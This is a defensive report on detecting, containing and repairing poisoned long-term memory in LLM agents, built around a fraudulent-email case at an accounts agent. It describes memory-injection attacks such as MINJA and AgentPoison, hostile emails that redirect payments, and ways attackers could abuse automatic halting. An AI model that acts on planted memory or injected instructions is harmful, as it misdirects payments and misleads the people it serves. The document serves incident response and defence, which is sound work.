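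The Who&When benchmark, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), tests whether models can identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. The best step accuracy was only about 14%, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026). Models were better at naming the responsible agent when they read the whole log at once, but better at finding the exact step when they read it in stages. Newer models may do better, though *ReplayRCA* (2026) still describes the benchmark's reported step accuracies as low. It cites evidence that complete traces and reproducible environments improve them. Who&When covers failures in groups of cooperating agents, so its scores are only a rough guide to tracing a poisoned memory.

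Mistakes are difficult to trace partly because they carry forward. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can look worse than the original mistake because they inherit it. Someone who reads only the 27 March log might blame the payment call, although the false number entered memory in a different session on 2 March.

Other methods search the context for the text that led to an answer. *TracLLM* (2025) does this for wrong answers that a user or another detector has already reported. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports high precision and recall in a test on a health-record agent that retrieved 50 texts from a memory containing three poisoned ones. Such a tool might find the note about the packaging supplier, but it could not find the email, which was not in the context on 27 March.

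### Replay as a causal test

Pan and colleagues' replays rewrote a suspect memory. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, delete it instead. After a harmful output, they remove one retrieved entry at a time and measure

influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output without m),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. They combine this score with a check for entries that contradict similar ones, and delete the highest-ranked suspects.

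They tested the method on MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user plants false reasoning in a shared memory. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded with GPT-4o.

| Entries deleted | Question answering | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Random entries | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| Suspects chosen by replay alone | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Suspects chosen by the contradiction check alone | 46.0% | 47.2% |
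| Suspects chosen by both | 0% | 0% |

The perfect scores depend on how the method weights the two signals. In question answering, the attack never succeeded when replay had 60% of the weight, but it succeeded 34% of the time at 40% and 29% of the time at 80%. A company auditing its own agent would not know the best weight in advance. The study also measures attack success after deletion, not how many of the deleted entries were poisoned.

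The method stopped working when about a quarter of the memory was poisoned. In question answering, attack success after the audit rose from zero with 20% of entries poisoned to 60% with 25%. When several entries support the same harmful action, removing only one doesn't change the action in the replay, so each entry appears harmless. An investigator who knows which entries share a source or a parent can test removing them together.

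For the accounts agent, changing the number is a better test than deleting the note. Deleting the note shortens the context and may let another entry take its place in the search results. If the investigator replaces the false number with a made-up one and that number then appears in the test payment, the agent is clearly taking the number from the note.

A replay also has to reproduce the original conditions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model and tools that failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched one another in all 24 test states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when the failure rate was 20%. The snapshot had not recorded the position in the sequence of random numbers,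 and restoring that position made every copy match the live run. The final task result was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the differences.

The investigator should therefore first replay the session with nothing changed. If the wrong payment doesn't recur, its absence from a second replay without the note proves little about whether the note caused it. The test system also has to show the invoice as unpaid, as it was on 27 March, or the agent may decline to pay it just because it's marked as paid.

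A model on a provider's servers may answer differently each time, so comparing one run with the note to one without it gives only weak evidence. Suppose three runs with the note all produce the wrong payment and three without it do not. If the note made no difference, the chance that all three wrong payments would fall in the runs with the note is 1 in 20. With five runs of each kind and the same split, the chance is 1 in 252.

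### From the payment back to the email

With these records, the investigation can run backwards from the wrong payment.

| Starting point | Record needed | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| The payment | The values passed to the payment tool, and the session identifier | The account differs from the supplier file, and the payment came from the session of 27 March |
| The session of 27 March | Every retrieved entry, including any loaded automatically | A note contains the same account number, and the invoice does not |
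| The note | A copy of the memory and the session's starting state, for a replay | The payment changes when the number in the note changes |
| The note's origin | Its write record, source and parent entries | The agent wrote it on 2 March from an email in the supplier's name |
| The email | The original message and the mail server's checks on the sender | The message did not come from the supplier's domain |

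If the agent had first put the email into a session summary and later written the note from that summary, the summary would be the note's parent. Without a link to the summary, the trail would stop at text the agent wrote itself. The investigator should also follow links forward from the note to any later entries based on it.

Tracing the number to an email does not prove fraud. A number from a genuine but outdated message could also be traced to the inbox, although that message would pass the sender checks.

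### The privacy cost of full logs

Storing the logs is probably a smaller problem than keeping them private. If each session's context took up 50 kilobytes, a provider with 200 tenants and 100,000 daily sessions would log about 5 gigabytes a day. But those logs would contain copies of customers' emails, bank details and staff conversations. A thief who broke into them might get more than the agent's memory ever held. If a user asks the company to delete a memory, the same information may remain in the logs of every session that retrieved it.

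Deleting logs early reduces this risk but can remove the evidence an audit needs. The fraud became visible 25 days after the agent saved the note, so a provider that deleted logs after 14 days would still have the note but not the log of the session that created it. A reasonable compromise is to keep identifiers, sources, parent links and hashes for as long as an entry exists, plus a period for investigation, and to delete the full text sooner unless an alarm triggers a hold.

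If a log stores hashes instead of text, an auditor can check whether a retrieved entry matches a surviving copy, but cannot restore an entry that somebody has edited or deleted. Hashes also may not hide short values. For example, a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers and compare the results with the log. Combining the text with a secret key before hashing prevents this, as long as the key is not stored with the log.

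The logs also need protection against changes. The descriptions of the tracing systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed did not mention signing or other safeguards that would reveal tampering. A company that rents the accounts agent would be relying on logs that its provider wrote and holds, even when the provider's own connector was at fault. The company could ask for a daily signed fingerprint of its log, which would expose later edits without giving it copies of other tenants' data.

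## How are a suspect session and its source isolated?

During a full audit, which can take days, the agent may use the false account number again. The company or its provider can prevent that by quarantining suspect material, which means keeping it out of use while preserving it for examination. Halting one session is rarely enough, because other sessions read the same memory store and the email that supplied the number is still in the inbox. Halting the whole service would stop the agent from using the number, but it would also delay payments to every honest supplier.

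### CoSAI's memory-injection playbook

The incident-response framework from CoSAI includes a playbook for memory injection. The cover gives the date 27 October 2025. (The approval line has the same day in 2026, apparently by mistake.) The playbook has seven steps:

1. Examine new memory entries for shifts in meaning, duplicates, and reasoning that leads from a harmless question to an attacker's answer.
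2. Decide whether an entry is suspicious. If it isn't, the workflow ends.
3. Suspend access to the poisoned segment of memory, and isolate the current session from "user-facing operations".
4. Alert security analysts, and send them a snapshot of the memory, the trace logs and the queries that the attacker seems to have used.
5. Compare the entry with earlier harmless reasoning to confirm the attack.
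6. Delete or relabel the poisoned entries, and reset or retrain the agent if the attack changed how it plans.
7. Log the incident for later audits.

Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI recommends different containment measures for different designs. The last column applies them to the accounts agent, which has features of several designs.

| Design | CoSAI's containment measures | Effect on the false account number |
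|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Validate input, filter content, make the model's output less random | Very little, since the number looks like ordinary text |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate the session, purge the conversation history | Removes it, along with everything else the agent remembers |
| Model that searches documents (RAG) | Quarantine the data source, validate what retrieval returns | Keeps the agent from reading the email again |
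| Agent with tools | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, cut permissions to the minimum | Prevents the payment but leaves the number in memory |
| Agent that also searches documents | Combine these measures, with attention to the interfaces between parts | Covers the email, the memory and the payment |

For a company with connectors, the playbook's weakest point is how it describes the attack. It calls MINJA indirect prompt injection, but CoSAI's own case study explains that a MINJA attacker sends ordinary queries as a user. The mistake matters because the two attacks have different sources. After a MINJA attack, the company should suspend the attacker's user account. In the accounts agent's case, an honest clerk sent the logged queries, and the source to isolate is an email. An analyst who received only the "suspected attacker query chain" from step 4 could investigate the clerk instead.

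CoSAI's playbook for ordinary prompt injection handles sources better. It calls for quarantining the session if the injection came from the user, filtering or removing the document if it came from the web, and taking the agent offline if it was in the agent's configuration. CoSAI's AgentPoison playbook calls for quarantining suspicious entries instead of the session. A company whose agent reads mail would benefit from using parts of both.

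The memory playbook also gives no threshold for calling an entry suspicious, no severity levels and no test of how well the steps work. CoSAI's only numerical threshold is in its training-data playbook, where a data point counts as anomalous above 0.85 on an unexplained scale. The memory playbook doesn't provide for false alarms either. Step 5 always leads to step 6, even if the analysts find the entry genuine, and no step releases the session.

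A security team could use the memory playbook from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) as a checklist, but would have to build the detector, choose the thresholds and write the commands itself. CoSAI wrote its playbooks in the style of CACAO, a standard for security procedures that software can run, but the actions in the memory playbook contain no commands. It also uses a playbook type and a decision step that are missing from CoSAI's own lists of CACAO terms. *Defending AI Systems*, a CoSAI post that introduces the framework, calls the playbooks "immediately usable", which is too generous for this one.

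### Copying the evidence first

CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment and to document each containment action. The order matters most when containment involves a memory reset or purge, since either would destroy the entry and its history. The playbook doesn't clearly follow this rule, because its memory snapshot first appears in the alert, after the quarantine, and no earlier step creates one.

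The copies should include the state of the vector database (the store that finds entries by comparing embeddings) and the model's raw outputs, which a replay may not reproduce. CoSAI also lists the model's weights. A company that rents an agent can't copy the weights, but it can record the model's name and version. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds the retrieval bundles (everything that retrieval supplied to the model) and recommends logs that reveal tampering. For the accounts agent, the same evidence file should include the original email and the mail server's checks on its sender.

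The company can hold payments at once and copy the evidence afterwards, because holding a payment does not change the memory store. Copying the evidence takes time, and the next payment run may be only hours away. Some agents save a summary to long-term memory when a session ends, as Bedrock Agents did in Unit 42's attack, so closing a suspect session normally could write the poison to memory again. It is safer to block memory writes, pause the session, copy its context and then end it.

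Analysts may want a model to help them read the evidence. CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools too, and suggests running them in an isolated environment. If the fraudulent email contained hidden instructions, an investigating agent with its own memory and mail access could also be compromised.

### How much to halt

The table lists six scopes for the earlier example, in which a provider has 200 tenants with 500 sessions a day each, and 51 of one tenant's sessions retrieved the suspect note. Each tenant is assumed to have one agent.

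| Scope | Evidence that justifies it | What it stops | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memory entry | The entry disagrees with an independent record, or flagged sessions retrieve it unusually often | New retrievals of that entry | Part of the work in about 51 sessions a day |
| One session | The session wrote or retrieved the entry | Further answers and actions in that session | One user's task |
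| One agent | Several sessions go wrong and nobody has found the entry, or somebody has altered the agent's skills or instructions | All of the agent's sessions | 500 sessions a day |
| One connector credential | One mailbox keeps supplying hostile content, or somebody is misusing the credential | Access through that credential | Every task that needs the mailbox |
| One tenant | Suspect entries appear throughout its memory, or it contains another tenant's data | All the tenant's agents, jobs and connections | The company's entire use of the service |
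| One connector for all tenants | The same fault appears in many tenants, or data crosses between them | All new data from that connector | Up to 100,000 sessions a day |

The company usually needs to isolate both the memory entry and its source. If it had revoked only the mail credential on the morning of 27 March, the agent could still have paid the fraudster, because the number had been in memory since 2 March. If it quarantines only the entry, the agent may read the same email next week and save the number again.

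Evidence that supports a wide halt often shows that a narrower one would be enough. In the faulty-connector example, all 200 tenants were affected, but the fault was in a new version that handled a tenth of their sessions. The provider could return those 10,000 daily sessions to the old version and leave the other 90,000 unchanged, provided its logs identify the connector version each session used.

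### What keeps running after a session stops

*SoK* recommends that responders revoke a suspect agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its queues and snapshot its sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs code. CoSAI's third step is narrower, and a session cut off from users might still call tools in the background. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists five boundaries that a compromise can cross: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, the agent and the place where its actions run, one agent and another, and the system and its environment. Isolating a session from users closes only the first boundary.

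Several things can outlast the session:

- Queued writes. An agent may hand a new memory to a background process, as HERMES does after some turns. The process can save the entry after the session has stopped.
- Scheduled jobs. If the agent has already scheduled a payment for 4 p.m., the payment system will carry it out unless somebody cancels it there. A scheduled task can also start a new session that loads the same memory.
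- Subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of a task. Each may have its own copy of the false number.
- Cached context. The software may keep a prepared copy of the memory so that it doesn't have to load it again. Quarantining the entry in the store doesn't change that copy.
- Other sessions that have already loaded the entry. In HERMES, these keep the number until they end.

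Retrieval logs identify the other sessions if the logs include entries the software loaded automatically. The investigator also needs to check for new skills, because quarantining a note about the supplier would not disable a payment procedure that the agent had built from it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks that persisted in session context, in memory and in reusable skills, and found skills the most vulnerable overall.

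Isolation is more urgent when agents share memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that corrupt entries can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent trusts the store. In an interview with Help Net Security, Cisco's Idan Habler recommends scanning data as it passes between agents and setting up procedures for rapid quarantine.

Giving each agent a separate context can limit the spread of hostile instructions. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested two robots, Alice and Bob, with hostile instructions only in what Alice observed. When a single model call chose both robots' actions, the instructions also affected Bob in three of five runs in one experiment and all five in another. Using a separate call for each robot prevented this, even though the robots still shared a memory. Separate calls did not protect a robot whose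 own observations contained the instructions.

An investigator usually can't halt only the part of a session that read a suspect email and trust the rest, because the results of all tool calls go into one context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tool calls in the agents it studied. The paper proposes giving each tool call only the data it needs, as an operating system does with separate programs, and describes this as feasible.

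### Tenant separation and how it fails

On a shared service, containment also depends on whether each tenant's memory is separate from the others'. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) examined ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0, and found that all three attach an identifier to each memory and check it at retrieval. ChatGPT and Claude use the user's account as the identifier. Mem0 keeps all memories in the same physical databases and filters them by user, agent, session and application.

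A vector store needs such a filter because it searches by similarity, regardless of who owns each entry. Two companies that buy from the same packaging supplier will have very similar notes about it, and an unfiltered search for one company's note could easily return the other's. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers simple similarity search especially vulnerable to such leaks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment called MemLeak, in which a pooled search returned entries belonging to other simulated users. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner, or checking the owner of each result could block the leak.

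Software can also reach a memory entry by its identifier, without a search. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, describes a reviewer responsible for one agent who guesses the identifier of another agent's entry. The reviewer could then try to approve, delete or merge that entry. The software now checks that the entry belongs to the reviewer's agent and returns the same error whichever check fails, so the reviewer learns nothing from the error. But all reviewers still share one credential, so the fix doesn't separate the staff of different companies.

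Missing labels are another risk. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a design in which the core software, not the prompt, decides which agent may read a memory. For a memory m and an agent a,

visible(m, a) = true if o(m) = a or s(m) = "shared", and false otherwise,

where o(m) is the agent that owns the memory and s(m) is its sharing policy. If the policy is missing or malformed, the software treats the memory as private. This is a sensible default, because a labelling error then hides an entry instead of exposing it. As written, though, the rule makes a shared memory visible to every agent. A service with several tenants would need a further condition, t(m) = t(a), where t is the tenant.

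Separating tenants doesn't protect colleagues within the same tenant from one another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in a shared knowledge base. When another user asks what the group has been doing, the agent may reveal unpublished work. Poisoned content can spread the same way, as it did when the second clerk relied on a note from the first clerk's session.

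Tenant separation failed at Asana, a project-management service, in a connector rather than a memory store. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 with a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another. Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline, fixed the code, and notified customers on 16 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or seen another organisation's data.

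The case also shows how halting a connector for everyone disrupts its users. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana disabled the connector from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. That was reasonable for a leak between organisations, since no single tenant could have isolated itself from the fault. Asana also asked customers to delete any data from other organisations. A customer whose agent had long-term memory would have to search the memory store for that data, because taking the server offline does not remove what an agent has already saved.

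Revoking a connector's access may also leave other credentials working. In *API Access Revoked*, an undated post on Asana's forum, Ngoroth reported losing access through the MCP connector while a personal access token still worked with Asana's ordinary interface. Asana was investigating a technical problem at the time, so the revocation may not have been deliberate. But a company that revokes a credential to contain an agent should check whether the agent holds any others.

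### Automatic halting and human approval

Software can halt an agent in seconds, while a person may take hours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attack that spreads rapidly from agent to agent can outpace a manual response. It adds that attacks through memory need an accepted write, a later retrieval and an agent with the authority to do something consequential. A person who is too late to block the write may therefore still be able to block the action it leads to, such as a payment.

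*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested automatic incident response on GPT-5 agents that wrote code, controlled a simulated household robot or used a web browser. Each AIR rule specifies a tool, an incident described in plain language and a remedy. After every use of that tool, the agent checks whether the incident has happened. If so, it carries out the remedy, ends its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

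The system detected more than 90% of incidents. On average, a check took 7 to 12 seconds and the response another 11 to 26. It raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the agents completed only 53 of them. That result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, which would wrongly halt about 17 of a tenant's 500 daily sessions.

None of the tests involved poisoned memory, and the design has two weaknesses for an accounts department. AIR checks for an incident after the agent has acted, which is too late for a payment the bank won't reverse. It also relies on the agent's own judgement, and an agent that trusts the false number could decide nothing is wrong unless the rule makes it check the supplier file. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing low-confidence cases to a person, but an agent misled by its memory may be confident.

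It is reasonable to quarantine memory entries and pause sessions automatically, because a mistake there does little harm and is easy to undo, and to require a person's approval for anything wider. In CoSAI's example of taking a model offline, an engineer carries out the step, an incident commander is accountable for it, and legal staff advise. That process is too slow for a single memory entry but suitable for a tenant or a shared connector. If the provider in the 200-tenant example automatically halted any tenant whose z exceeded 3, which takes 12 or more flagged sessions in a day, it would shut down about one healthy tenant a day, because an exact binomial calculation shows that chance alone produces that many on about 0.5% of days for each tenant.

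Read-only operation is a middle course in which the agent can still search and answer questions but can't make payments, send messages, change files or write to memory. The software should enforce this by withdrawing permissions, since a poisoned agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. It also has to restrict web requests, because requesting a web address can send data to an attacker, as the invisible images in ChatGPT did. The suspect entry still needs to be quarantined. Otherwise, a clerk who asks the read-only agent for a supplier's account number could be given the fraudster's and enter it on the bank's website.

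Attackers can exploit automatic halting. Someone who wants to disrupt the accounts department could send an email full of obvious injection phrases. If every session that read it stopped, one email could halt dozens of sessions in a morning. The attacker might also hope that the clerks will then work manually and copy account numbers straight from their inbox.

To reduce this risk, the company can have its software withhold an email from the connector once that email has caused two or three sessions to stop, then ask a person whether those sessions can resume. Before a wider halt, the software could require a second signal that an outsider can't produce just by sending email, such as a payment that doesn't match the supplier file. These precautions follow from how the attack would work, but none of the studies above tested them.

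### Isolating the false account number

On the morning of 27 March, the finance department has found the wrong number and put payments to the packaging supplier on hold. The company and its provider could then proceed as follows:

1. Make the agent read-only, including its memory, and stop its background writes and scheduled jobs.
2. Copy the suspect note, its write record, the contexts of open sessions, the retrieval logs and the original email.
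3. Quarantine the note, and search for other entries that contain the same number or that the agent derived from the note.
4. End every session that has loaded any of these entries, and clear cached copies. Check the payment system for transfers to the account that are already in the queue.
5. Move the email to a folder that the connector can't read, and hold new messages from the same sender for review.
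6. Ask the provider to search other tenants' memories for the account number, without revealing whose they are. A fraudster who wrote to one accounts department may have written to many.

The 2 March session ended weeks ago, so it can't be halted. If CoSAI's detector fired only now, "the current session" would be the second clerk's, and isolating only that session would leave the note available to everyone else.

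The afternoon's payment run can go ahead for the other suppliers if the clerks take every account number from the supplier file. The mail credential can stay active while only one message is suspect. The company should revoke it if the search in step 3 leads back to several hostile emails. It should suspend its whole tenancy only if it can no longer tell which of the agent's memories to trust.

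## How is poisoned memory removed and service restored?

By 27 March, the company has quarantined the note containing the fraudster's account number and made the agent read-only. It now has to remove the poisoned entries without losing the useful things the agent has learned, and then let the agent read mail and make payments again. The first step is to delete the note, but this won't change any other entries the agent may have written using it.

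### Four ways to clean a memory store

Suppose the agent's memory contains 600 entries, 200 of which came directly through the mail connector. The agent has saved 90 of the 600 since 2 March, counting all sources. Three of those 90 contain the false number: the original note, a summary of the packaging supplier's details and a payment procedure. The agent wrote the summary and the procedure from the note, so their records list the agent as the source.

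| Method | Entries deleted | Poison it misses | Good memory it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry somebody found | 1 | The summary and the procedure | None, unless the entry also contains something useful |
| Delete everything from the mail connector | 200 | The summary and the procedure | 199 entries |
| Roll back to the snapshot of 1 March | 90 | Anything planted before that date or stored outside the snapshot | 87 entries, plus any corrections to older ones |
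| Wipe the store | 600 | Copies outside the store, such as skill files and cached context | 597 entries |

Deleting only the memories that came from the fraudster's address would destroy far less than deleting every memory that came through the connector, but it would miss any that came from the fraudster's other addresses. Rolling back requires a snapshot older than the attack, so a provider that keeps snapshots for 14 days would have no clean one by 27 March. All four methods leave the email in the inbox, where the agent can read it again.

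Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* compares several recovery methods on a small agent that reads local files. One of them, selective replay, uses a record of which items each memory came from. Once someone identifies a bad item, the software withdraws every memory derived from it, then repeats only the affected memory writes without the bad input. If it can't do this safely, it returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats everything that happened afterwards.

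The table shows results for attacks that use explicit instructions against an agent that retrieves separate memories. The third column shows the agent's accuracy on a later question that depends on good memory.

| Method | Attack still succeeds | Accuracy from good memory | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the bad item | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Wipe everything | 0% | 0% | 8 |
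| Roll back and repeat later work | 0% | 75% | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 75% | 9 |

The agent needed eight calls even without recovery. Selective replay added one call and rollback added nine. Withdrawing the derived memories without repeating the writes also left accuracy at zero, because those writes had produced useful facts as well as poison. When the agent kept one rolling summary instead of separate memories, selective replay always had to fall back on rollback, so it no longer saved calls.

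These results came from eight scripted task sequences with a rule-based stand-in for the model. Uyar then ran two of the sequences three times each with Qwen2.5-14B. The attack survived all six runs without recovery and none of the six with selective replay, which also kept the useful facts. In every test, the bad item was already identified, the log was complete and the software took no outside actions. The accounts department would start with none of these advantages.

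### Recovery-Completeness

PurgeBench, a recovery benchmark in *memorywire*, scores a clean-up by both the poison it removes and the useful memory it keeps. The test planted 30 poisoned entries in a memory store and compared seven procedures. The entries belonged to five classes: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. The score is

Recovery-Completeness = [2EU / (E + U)] × R,

where E is eradication, U is retained utility and R is resistance to re-emergence. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of E and U.

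Suppose a procedure removes 8 of 10 poisoned entries and keeps 180 of 200 useful ones, so E is 0.8 and U is 0.9. Their harmonic mean is 1.44 / 1.7, or about 0.85. Multiplying by an R of 0.9 gives a final score of about 0.76. The harmonic mean prevents a procedure from scoring well on one measure alone. Wiping the store gives E = 1 and U = 0, which have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of zero. Doing nothing gives E = 0 and U = 1, so it also scores zero.

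The best procedure deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. It removed the direct, laundered, dormant and procedural classes, because a source label can identify a bad entry even when its text is plausible. The content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036 when used as a clean-up procedure, because the planted entries were plausible falsehoods with no injection patterns or leaked secrets to detect.

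Removal by source left entangled entries in place, because in these a harmful instruction is part of an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. For example, a clerk's note might contain both a supplier's correct delivery days and a fraudster's account number, so deleting the note to remove the false number also loses the delivery days. No automatic procedure removed entangled entries without also destroying good memory. The recovery tool in *memorywire* therefore quarantines suspected cases for a person to review.

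Even the winning score is compatible with considerable damage. The paper gives only the combined score, but if each class had six entries, removing four classes gives E = 0.8. With no re-emergence, a score of 0.64 would then mean the procedure kept only about 53% of useful memory. If it instead kept all the useful memory, R would be only 0.72.

The result also depends on accurate source labels. Removing entries by source eliminated the laundered ones, so they must still have been labeled untrusted. Many agents lose the label when they rewrite an email as a memory, as the accounts agent did with its summary and procedure. The author created the memory format, the benchmark and the winning procedure, and acknowledges that this was a self-evaluation. An independent test on a store with missing labels could produce a much lower score.

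Software can also fail to carry out a correct instruction. In the author's compatibility tests, deleting a record by its identifier had no effect through the adapter for Cognee, one of the supported memory systems. With the adapters for Mem0, Letta and Cognee, a request to expire old memories matched every entry if it specified no conditions. An administrator should preview a bulk deletion and inspect the store afterwards.

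### Agents that repair their own memory

A company might ask the agent to clean up its own memory. Chen and colleagues tested this in MemSecBench, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. After each successful poisoning, they copied the memory and gave the agent a standard repair request that did not identify the bad entry. They then compared the memory before and after the repair, ignoring the agent's account of what it had done.

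A repair succeeded only if it removed or neutralised the poison and preserved every good memory that the case required. The table gives the average outcome across the 24 combinations.

| | All required good memory kept | Some good memory lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poison removed or neutralised | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Poison remained | 6.4% | 7.3% |

Repairs left the poisoned entry in place in 13.7% of cases and damaged good memory in 37.5%. A company that checked only whether the poisoned entry was gone would count 86.3% of repairs as successful, including some that had damaged good memory.

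Success varied greatly with the combination of agent and memory system, even when the model was the same. These are the successful repair rates with GPT-5.5:

| Memory system | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in memory | 87.50% | 51.18% |
| Mem0 | 85.98% | 61.99% |
| Mem0-Graph | 86.73% | 35.02% |
| A-MEM | 93.26% | 23.97% |

A-MEM had the highest repair rate with OpenClaw and the lowest with HERMES, so providers can't choose a memory system for its repair rate without testing it on their own agent. Across all models and memory systems, the average repair rate was about 70% for OpenClaw and 42% for HERMES.

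Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination and used a model to judge the results. In a sample of 500 judgements from across the benchmark, the model's judgements matched one human reviewer's 90.6% of the time and another's 91.8%, so small differences between systems may not be meaningful. The test was also harder than the accounts department's task, because the agent had to find the poison itself. An investigator who has already identified the note can delete it directly instead of relying on the agent to choose what to delete.

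### Entries derived from the bad one

Along with the summary and the payment procedure, an embedding of the deleted note may remain in a search index, and a readable copy may remain in a cache. If the summary remains, the agent can use it to write a new note containing the false number. *MemoryDojo* found that how far poison spreads this way varies between memory systems.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey from October 2026, says recovery is harder to prove than an attack because one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, while a recovery has to deal with every place from which the poison could influence the agent again. The survey lists summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans, shared files and outputs sent outside the system among these places. It recommends quarantining these items and recording how they are related before deleting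 anything.

The survey also recommends a deletion report, which should include:

- the incident, the deleted item and the reason for deleting it;
- the stores and derived items that investigators checked, and the tests they ran;
- any stores they could not reach;
- any remaining copies, and any cases in which the poison still influenced the agent.

The report would support claims only about the derived items that investigators found. The survey found little research on repairing derived items or on testing agents after they resume learning.

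*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that follows these links automatically. Each record lists the records it came from. When somebody withdraws a record, the system finds everything derived from it. It withdraws derived beliefs and quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies so that it can rebuild them from sources that are still valid. It logs reversible actions for correction and marks irreversible ones, such as a completed refund, as effects it could not undo.

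In 24 simulated refund tasks, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that caused no harmful refunds with any of the five models tested. An automated check of 5.5 million possible system states also found no violations of MemTX's repair rules. However, those rules cover only the links the software recorded. In one group of harder tests, where agents copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it, every model failed every case with all nine methods. Li and colleagues explain that an agent can copy text without declaring its source, which leaves the software with no link to follow.

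The accounts department can partly make up for missing links by searching for the false account number, because the digits must stay the same for the fraud to work. A false rule, such as "this supplier doesn't need purchase orders", is harder to find because the agent may have reworded it in each copy.

### Repeated payments and restored permissions

Rolling back an agent's memory does not reverse payments the agent has made, but it can erase the agent's record of them. Suppose the agent paid a printer's invoice for £4,000 on 10 March and saved a note of the payment. If its memory is then restored from a 1 March snapshot, which lists the invoice as due, the agent could pay it again. To prevent this, the payment software should check the invoice number against completed payments before sending any money.

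A similar risk arises if the connection fails just after the agent sends a payment, because the agent may not know whether the bank received it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes AID-Guard, a design that keeps the original authorisation reserved until the outcome is known. It allows a second attempt only after confirming that the first had no effect and blocking it from arriving late. This prevents a duplicate payment but does not repair the agent's memory.

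Rollback can also restore a permission that the company has withdrawn. Suppose the agent could pay invoices of up to £5,000 without a second clerk's approval until the finance department ended that arrangement on 15 March. If the agent's memory holds the permission, restoring the older snapshot brings it back. Rollback could also bring back personal information that a user asked the company to delete on 12 March. The company should therefore keep permissions and deletion requests outside the memory store, and reapply every permission change and deletion made since the snapshot before the agent starts work.

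The survey *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed, or about 6%, expose any rollback mechanism. It describes its collection as a limited map of the field, so this figure isn't an estimate of how many commercial products support rollback. The survey also treats rollback as a possible attack surface. For example, someone who had lost a permission might try to trigger a rollback that restored it.

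### Tests before the connector is reconnected

The company should test the agent with payments disabled before reconnecting it to mail. In the table, "evaluated" means researchers used a similar check in an experiment. Those experiments did not measure whether an agent that passed the check was safe to put back into service.

| Test | What counts as a pass | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The connector cannot fetch the fraudulent email from the inbox, an archive or an old thread | Recommended |
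| Remaining copies | Nobody finds the false number in memory, summaries, indexes, skills or caches | Recommended |
| Repeated request | The agent no longer uses the false number when asked to prepare the payment | Evaluated by Gao and colleagues |
| Withdrawn entries | Retrieval does not return the quarantined note | Evaluated by Shen and colleagues |
| Good memory | Required entries are still present, and the agent can use them | Evaluated by Chen and colleagues, and by Uyar |
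| Re-emergence | The number does not return after the agent has saved new memories | Evaluated in *memorywire*; longer tests recommended |
| Payments and permissions | The agent's records match the payment system and current permissions | Recommended |
| New test email | The agent does not save a made-up account number from a harmless test message | Recommended |

The test for withdrawn entries is necessary because none of the five memory systems that Shen and colleagues tested enforced withdrawal in every case.

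Gao and colleagues also ran their removal test on the repeated request, this time deleting the planted entries from the store itself. For each of the three attack structures, more than 90% of the previously corrupted responses became clean. The researchers knew which entries to delete, so a real clean-up could do worse.

One correct answer is weak evidence that the agent has recovered. If the agent still used the false number in one run out of ten, the company would need 29 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. The runs should use different wordings and include requests that would trigger the payment procedure as well as the note.

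If the agent passes, the company can restore its access in stages. It can first let the agent read mail without saving anything, then allow new memories that a clerk approves, and finally restore payments. Payments to the packaging supplier should stay on hold until the supplier confirms its account.
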